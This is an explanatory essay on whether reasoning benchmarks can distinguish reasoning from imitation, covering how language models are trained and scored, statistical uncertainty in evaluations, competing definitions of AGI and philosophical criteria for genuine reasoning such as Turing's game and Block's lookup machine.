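# Measuring Progress Toward Artificial General Intelligence: Can Reasoning Benchmarks Tell Reasoning from Imitation?

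## What a benchmark score is and why imitation can produce one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. Nobody can measure that breadth directly, so researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. AI companies cite the scores when they argue that AGI is close or already here. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's launch page for a new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed 99.9% on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games and 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI.

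Critics reply that a system can earn such scores by imitation. Its training text contains many worked solutions, and a system that reproduces them or imitates their style will get many answers right whether or not it reasons. Both sides accept the scores but disagree about what produced them. Judging this dispute requires some knowledge of how these systems learn and how they are scored.

### From predicting text to solving problems

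A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training slightly adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). To write, the network picks a token according to the probabilities it assigns, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

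A network with only this training continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers add further stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes a common order: pretraining on general text, a "midtraining" stage, supervised finetuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

Reinforcement learning turns a language model into a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. It trains the model on tasks whose outcomes a program can check, so no person has to rate the answers.

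Guo and colleagues give the procedure in detail for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for which they skipped supervised finetuning altogether. For each question the model produced 16 attempts, each with some written reasoning and then an answer. A program scored every attempt. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the known one, and in coding it could run the submitted code against test cases. (Attempts also earned a reward for keeping to the required layout.) The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the other 15 by computing its "advantage":

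A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the attempt's own reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less so, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

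Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts grew longer, and it checked its work and changed its approach more often, although the researchers had not set out to teach either behavior. They rewarded only the final answer and the layout. A sound derivation and a lucky shortcut that reach the same answer therefore earn the same reward, and they would also get the same score on a benchmark that marks only final answers.

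### What goes into a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. Its example is GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which gives credit only when an answer matches the key. Other benchmarks use multiple choice, or have a second language model grade longer answers.

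Test sets can be public or private. Anyone can inspect a public set and rerun the test, but its items may end up in the next model's training text. Keeping a set private protects it from leaking but makes it harder for outsiders to check. The foundation behind the puzzle games in OpenAI's announcement uses a "semi-private" set, whose items are unpublished but pass through a company's servers whenever the foundation tests that company's model.

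The human baseline is the measured result of people on the same tasks. Guo and colleagues compared their model with the average AIME contestant. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* used a baseline from about 500 members of the general public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. "Human level" therefore means the level of a good mathematics student on AIME, but that of an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar game on ARC-AGI-3.

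The least visible part is the harness, the software around the model during a test. It controls what input the model receives, what carries over from one step to the next and which tools the model can run. The choice of harness can greatly affect the score. ARC Prize recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### Why imitation is a serious rival explanation

Guo and colleagues report that their model's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", or text in which someone works through a problem. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure to reasoning traces lets the model generate plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning then picks out and strengthens the good ones. On this account, reinforcement learning works at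 least partly by selecting among ways of solving problems that were already in the training text.

How much practice a model has had also changes what a question tests. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has met three problems of the GSM8K type with one that has met 10,000. The first model's fourth problem may still call for adaptive, multi-step work, while the second model's 10,001st can be closer to muscle memory. This is a thought experiment, but the difficulty is real because a right answer earns the same mark in both cases and outsiders seldom know what a commercial model was trained on.

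Some evidence counts against the simplest account of imitation, in which the model looks up a stored answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) traced which pretraining documents most influenced the outputs of two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. For three simple kinds of mathematics problem, they usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate steps. Instead, they tended to demonstrate a method, with a formula or code, and the same document often influenced many questions of one kind. The study searched only 2.5 billion tokens of the training text, so some answers may have been in the rest. But the same limit applied to the factual questions, and the study still often found their answers.

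So on easy problems, these two models seem to have taken methods more than answers from their training text. People disagree about whether applying a borrowed method, as students also do, counts as reasoning or as a better grade of imitation, and a percentage of right answers does not resolve the disagreement.

### Turing's imitation game

The idea of judging a machine by its answers goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about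 fifty years computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

Turing chose to judge the machine only by its typed answers, not by its looks, its voice or how it arrives at those answers. He conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose the game because its thinking was too unlike a human's. The game also rewards resemblance to people over ability. Turing expected a good machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away.

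Turing answered the worry about rote learning by pointing out that examiners use oral examinations to discover whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his sample dialogue, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a line of a sonnet, then follows up on each reply. Questions that depend on what one has just said are hard to prepare for. But Turing was trying to rule out a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on, whereas a model trained on trillions of tokens of human writing has a great many follow-up questions in its training data.

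Most benchmarks use the same fixed set of questions for every system, with no follow-ups. This makes scores comparable, which Turing's game never did well, but the lack of follow-ups removes his main protection against parroting.

### Whether the test measures what its name promises

Psychologists have long had to test things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. Their central requirement for such tests is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A high score on a reasoning benchmark is evidence of reasoning if the benchmark has high construct validity, but it may be irrelevant or misleading if the validity is low.

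Validity can fail in ordinary ways. AIME contestants cannot use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that success on those problems would not predict success with larger numbers. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as logic, and one cannot tell from a wrong answer which skill failed.

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark authors deal with such problems. They filtered 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, using keywords, automated screening and manual checks to select 445 benchmarks. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed these benchmarks, 18.5% of which concerned reasoning.

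| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, which makes the first figure less reassuring. The percentages are also approximate, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside these conferences. The bottom row is probably the most reliable, since checking whether a paper contains a statistical test requires little judgment.

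More recently, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined whether "reasoning" benchmarks measure anything distinct. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how 48 of those benchmarks ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. A statistical model with one underlying ability also predicted the answers to individual questions about as well as a model with a separate ability for each benchmark. In a further comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

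A broad general ability could raise scores on every kind of test, and Desai and colleagues did not remove its effect, so their result is compatible with models that both know a lot and reason well. Even so, the word "reasoning" in a benchmark's title is rather weak evidence of what the benchmark measures.

### How far luck can move a score

Even a perfectly valid test contains only some of the questions its authors could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool and asks how far the score might have moved with a different draw. The usual measure is the standard error. When every item is simply right or wrong, it is

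standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the proportion right and n the number of items. For a model that gets 75% on 100 items, this is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or about 0.043, which is 4.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 66.5% to 83.5%. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

A comparison of two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. If both score around 75% on 100 items, the standard error of the difference is about 6.1 points, and a gap has to reach 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question when both took the same test, because models tend to miss the same questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the standard error falls to 4.3 points and a gap of about 8.5 is enough.

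OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.0% and its predecessor at 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The standard error of that difference is about 2 points without pairing the models' results by question, so the 1.4-point lead could easily be luck. Luck does not plausibly explain DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 62-point gain on the 2024 AIME, even though the competition had only 30 problems, which puts the standard error near 8 points at the higher score.

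The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but they often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question in several languages. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that below a few hundred items the standard method usually gives error bars that are too small, so the 4.3 points above are better read as a minimum. The method fails near the top of the scale. If a model gets all 100 items right, the formula gives an error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 97% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

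## Choosing a definition of general intelligence

Researchers have used the term "artificial general intelligence" since 1997 without agreeing on how to tell whether a system qualifies. Mark Gubrud introduced it that year in a paper on military technology. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Later definitions differ in both what they measure and where they set the threshold, so a system can be AGI under one and fall far short under another.

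Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check this claim against several definitions of AGI. The claim held only under the definition that equates AGI with good performance on tasks. It failed under definitions based on graded levels and human psychological tests, and under that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who equates intelligence with the efficiency of acquiring skill at new tasks. The claim could not be judged under an economic definition because nobody had supplied evidence that the systems could replace labor.

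One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is more an illustration than a finding. But the disagreement clearly comes from vague wording. As Aguilera Briones points out, a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions.

### Economic value

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The definition has no scoring rule, so anyone who applies it has to supply one. If AI outperformed people in six of an economy's ten occupations, but those six paid only 35% of all wages, it would outperform people at most work when measured by occupations but not when measured by wages. Applying the definition also requires deciding whether "outperform" means doing better work or doing the same work for less money, and whether manual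 labor counts.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes the definition to require that one would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and judges that the models of early 2026 clearly fell short of that standard.

OpenAI has described AGI in more than one way. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft have also reportedly treated AGI as a system that can generate $100 billion in profit. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as less concerned with AGI than the Charter.

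Critics object that economic value is a value judgment. Wages depend on law, custom and scarcity as well as on how much thought a job takes, and raising one's own children is unpaid. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a sample definition by Attard-Frost, who describes intelligence in general as "value-dependent cognitive performance" that the people measuring it help to construct.

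A defender of the economic definition can reply that every list of tasks involves a judgment of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues, who use a battery of human tests, had to decide how much each ability counts, and they gave musical judgment 1% of the total and motor skill nothing. The economic definition at least leaves that decision to many buyers and employers, and it bears directly on what will happen to jobs. This seems a fair defense of the Charter's wording but not of the profit target, because a product can earn billions without being generally intelligent, as Hendrycks and colleagues observe of the iPhone.

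A more practical difficulty with defining general intelligence by economic value is that a system produces such value only after someone deploys it, and a law or a union contract could prevent that however capable the system is. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, would therefore ask whether a system could do the work, not whether it already does. That removes the difficulty, but evaluators can then no longer use the economic statistics that made the definition look measurable, and must go back to writing tests.

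### Universal intelligence

Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on human jobs or human tests. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they went through definitions from psychology and condensed them into one sentence: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

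- π is the agent, meaning anything that chooses its next action from the history so far. It could be a program or a person.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a right guess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
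- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favored simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

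A specialized system scores low on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none in others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only records which actions led to reward after which observations, because that program learns at least some regularity in almost every environment.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Proving that a program's length is K(μ) requires showing that no shorter program describes the same environment. Some of the shorter programs may run forever, and no general procedure can identify all of those that do. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

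Legg and Hutter accept this but answer that a definition is not a test. They compare the problem to defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of checks, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. They argue that it is better to define the ideal cleanly and keep improving the tests. The same reasoning applies to defining intelligence as a score on a fixed benchmark. Legg and Veness later worked on building a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and conceded that it was not straightforward.

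The weighting has also drawn criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of relating intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter defend that appeal by arguing that ordinary intelligence tests already reward simplicity. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next number.

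The weights also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter say the difference between reasonable languages is a small constant number of bits, but a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

The bigger problem for judging a claim about AGI is that the formula doesn't define a human-level score. Legg and Hutter did not know how high a person would score, but thought it might not be much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specializes in processing human senses. Universal intelligence can in principle rank two agents, but the value of Υ for "human level" would also be unknown.

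### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, restore the comparison with humans. They rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is how many tasks it does that well. The examples are their own ratings from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
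| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
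| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet |

"Narrow" means a clearly defined task or set of tasks. "General" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system's level is the level it reaches on most of those tasks, even if it does much better on a few. The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate, fluent adults.

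Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions of AGI on their scale. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that existing language models were already AGI because they could do so many things, which corresponds to Emerging AGI. Legg's own earlier description, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, fits Competent AGI. OpenAI's economic threshold is closest to Virtuoso AGI, three levels above Emerging AGI.

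The obvious gap in this scheme is that it doesn't define "most". Morris and colleagues provide no list of tasks and decline to say what share of them a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high but probably below 100%. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 85% of tasks is a Competent AGI if the threshold is 80%, but not if it is 90%.

"Levels of AGI" argues that the benchmark has to keep growing as testers add new tasks, because nobody can list every task a general intelligence could do. It also notes that people count as generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven. Testers can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. This method works better for ruling out a level than for confirming one. According to Todd, a 2025 update of the paper still placed current systems at the Emerging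 level.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to classifying systems as only narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that their scheme, published in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), instead uses five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This scheme more accurately describes systems that can do a great deal but not everything, though it does not settle which degree should be called AGI.

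### A battery of human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, tried to supply the missing task list. They define AGI as a system whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an influential model of human mental abilities, to decide what that versatility consists of.

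The theory comes from more than a century of testing people. People who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on another, and researchers use a statistical method called factor analysis to group tests into abilities based on such patterns. The resulting hierarchy has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

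From the broad abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten components and gave each a weight of 10%. A total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
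| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and reordering a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | interpreting and generating images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
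| Speed | reading speed, reaction time | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These figures are out of date, but a copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' project page from August 2026 still lists only these two models. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. The totals are also imprecise. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and graders judge by hand whether a system can do each task, so different graders can reach different totals.

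The deeper objection is that the structure of human ability need not fit machines. Factor analysis shows which abilities go together in people. Someone who has mastered calculus can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, so a person's mathematics score is some evidence of their other abilities. GPT-5, however, got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Desai and colleagues found weak separation between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, which also suggests that abilities group differently in models. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that human psychological tests might not be valid for computers and that evaluators should check their validity before using them.

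Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. If AGI means matching people, a list of human abilities is a reasonable checklist, however the machine works inside. That seems right, but it does not show that each test measures the same ability in a machine as in a person. For example, a question that isolates memory in a person may measure something else in a machine that can search the web.

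The choice of abilities and weights also affects the result. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the 33 authors, has listed 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). The AGI score leaves out six of them, including touch, smell and bodily movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but keeps only five domains and gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight. A system with no body but perfect scores in the other four domains would get 50% on that scale, while on the Hendrycks scale it would lose no points for lacking a body.

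Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weights are one option among many. They warn that a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

### One uneven profile, three totals

How much a serious weakness matters depends on the method of combining scores. Suppose one system scores 95 out of 100 on eight abilities and 2 on each of the other two, while a second system scores 60 on all ten. The first system ranks higher by arithmetic mean (76.4 to 60), but the second ranks higher by geometric mean (60 to about 44), which penalizes very low scores more heavily.

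The uneven system's arithmetic mean is (8 × 95 + 2 × 2)/10 = 76.4. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of its ten scores, is (95⁸ × 2²)^(1/10), or about 43.9. The strictest rule uses the lowest score as the total.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight abilities at 95, two at 2 | 76.4 | 43.9 | 2 |
| All ten at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The uneven system scores 16 points higher than the other under the first rule and 16 points lower under the second. The rules also give different weight to improvements in weak abilities. Raising the uneven system's two weak abilities from 2 to 10 adds only 1.6 points to the arithmetic mean but almost 17 to the geometric mean.

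Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong choice because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. In people, reasoning relies on working memory and learning relies on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability limits the others. Fourati recalculated the published scores with stricter averages. GPT-5 fell from 58% (the total in an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper) to 16% with a geometric mean, and to 0% with a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. GPT-4 fell from 27% to 0% with either mean.

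The 16% depends on how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so its true geometric mean is 0%. Fourati avoided this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number had been a hundred times smaller, the result would have been about 10%. A geometric mean therefore depends heavily on how one treats scores too low to measure well. Fourati's preferred summary averages over a range of rules, from the harmonic mean to the arithmetic mean, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%, though choosing the range is still a matter of judgment.

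Strict rules also give absurd results for people. Under the weakest-ability rule, someone born deaf would have almost no general intelligence, because they would score close to zero on much of auditory processing. A missing long-term memory probably limits a system far more than a missing sense of rhythm, but none of these formulas can reflect that difference unless someone decides in advance which abilities are indispensable, so the separate scores are more informative than any total.

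### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that again includes Legg and Morris, do not use a single total score. Their 2026 framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

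The DeepMind framework only partly overlaps with the Hendrycks list. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, and GPT-5 lost seven points on it. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to report speed but do not count it as a faculty, partly because it depends on hardware. Metacognition and attention are separate faculties in the DeepMind framework but are not among the ten Hendrycks abilities.

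Evaluators first test the system on many tasks for each faculty, preferably unpublished tasks that an independent party has checked. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They then calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each.

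A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties does at least as well as half of the people sampled on each. This is a high bar, because a typical adult is below the median on at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the real share is larger, but such a person is still unusually well-rounded.

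The paper's only profiles are three hypothetical examples, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. For now the framework is a plan for measuring AGI and cannot confirm or refute anyone's claim to have built it.

The taxonomy is open to the same objection about human structure, and Burnell and colleagues largely accept it. They think some parts of human cognition probably do not matter for machines, and they note that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They defend the taxonomy as a starting point and argue that a system well behind people on one of the ten faculties does not match the generality of human intelligence, whatever else it can do.

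The two frameworks also treat workarounds differently. A model with poor long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and judge memory by how well the system keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism. They admit that this makes intelligence depend on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator, and that internet access could turn a test of memory into a test of search. They leave such cases to each test's designers.

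Their definition of reasoning, however, is not entirely neutral about mechanism. They say the taxonomy concerns what a system can accomplish, not how, but add that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly reserve on-the-spot reasoning for new problems that a system cannot solve just by applying learned habits and schemas. A percentile doesn't show how a system reached a right answer or what it had seen before, so it can't establish whether the answer meets either condition.

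## Deciding what would count as genuine reasoning

Evaluators who want to exclude answers that come from pattern matching and habit need some way to recognize them. Nwadike and colleagues offer definitions for this purpose, dividing the ways a model can reach a right answer into memorization, comprehension and reasoning.

Memorization means reproducing text from training almost word for word. Nwadike and colleagues give an example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects. The task is to name the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something, and the right option is "appeal to ignorance". They say that even a person could not typically derive this label without having met it before. That may be too strong, because "ignorance" hints at missing evidence and there are only four options, but recalling the label is certainly the easiest way to answer.

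Comprehension is their name for learned associations that survive rewording. In a question from another test, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the test-taker has to choose where he might go. "People" is so close to "populated areas" that a model can pick the right option without any intermediate steps. (In ordinary usage, comprehension means a good deal more than this.)

They define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps in which each result affects what to try next and when to stop. One of their examples describes a study in which a special program for children aged 3 to 5 improved the children's chances at school. The study concludes that a similar program would help all children, and the task is to choose the option that shows what is wrong with this argument. The correct option is that many of the children had already received some other education without the investigators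 knowing. Finding it requires working out how each option would affect the argument.

This is narrower than the everyday meaning. The definition seems to exclude someone who adds a column of figures by a fixed routine, because they never have to decide what to try next. A bigger difficulty is that evaluators cannot apply the definitions using only final answers. If the question about the children's program was in the training text, a model could recall that the answer was D, so Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to look at the steps as well.

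### Three kinds of criterion

The criteria that researchers use to identify reasoning are behavioral, procedural or mechanistic.

A behavioral criterion requires right answers across a whole family of problems. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built such a family from puzzles about people standing in a line. Each puzzle gives the order of every pair of neighbors, in statements like "Amy is in front of Bob", and the model must say whether one person is in front of another. A program can generate lines of any length and word each puzzle in several equivalent ways without changing the rule for solving it. A model meets the criterion only if it is right on every version at every length, so a single wrong answer shows that it fails. Because the family is infinite, any number of right answers supports a claim only about the lengths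 and wordings tested.

A procedural criterion applies to the steps that a model writes before its answer. Nwadike and colleagues want these steps to be valid and faithful. Steps are valid if each is correct under the rules of the subject and they fit with one another and with the conclusion. They are faithful if they reflect what the model relied on to reach its answer. To check faithfulness, a tester can change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes too. Neither property guarantees the other, because a model may write a sound derivation that had no influence on its answer, or rely on a derivation that contains a mistake. Programs can check validity in arithmetic and formal proofs. In most other subjects, a grader has to judge whether the steps look right, which is weaker evidence.

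A mechanistic criterion requires the model to represent the structure of the problem internally, for example by keeping track of each person's place in the line, and to use that representation to produce its answer. Evidence of this internal computation is the most direct of the three kinds, but outsiders can rarely get it because companies do not share the internals of many leading models.

### Block's lookup machine

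A system could in theory meet a behavioral criterion without reasoning. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would do this in conversation.

Block starts with every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, since English has finitely many words. A very large team of programmers keeps the ones in which all of one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these conversations. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply, the machine searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far.

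This machine would pass any conversation test of a fixed length, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. That processing need not resemble human thought. Block accepts that Martians with a very different psychology could be intelligent, but he rules out a system that only looks up its replies.

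One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour-long conversation contains about 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That is a good answer about definitions, but someone judging a real system's score needs to know what real systems can store.

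A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, which fit in a small computer file. For pairs of twenty-digit numbers, the table needs about 10^20 × 10^20 = 10^40 entries. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque estimated that people could then build storage for at most about 10^20 numbers. Storage has improved since, but not by a factor of 10^20.

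A partial table would not help much either. Even if each of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens had been a different twenty-digit sum, the chance that a randomly chosen sum was among them would be less than one in 10^26. A system that gets a hundred random twenty-digit sums right is therefore not looking them up. The ordinary method for adding by hand, with a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying, fits on a page and works for every such sum.

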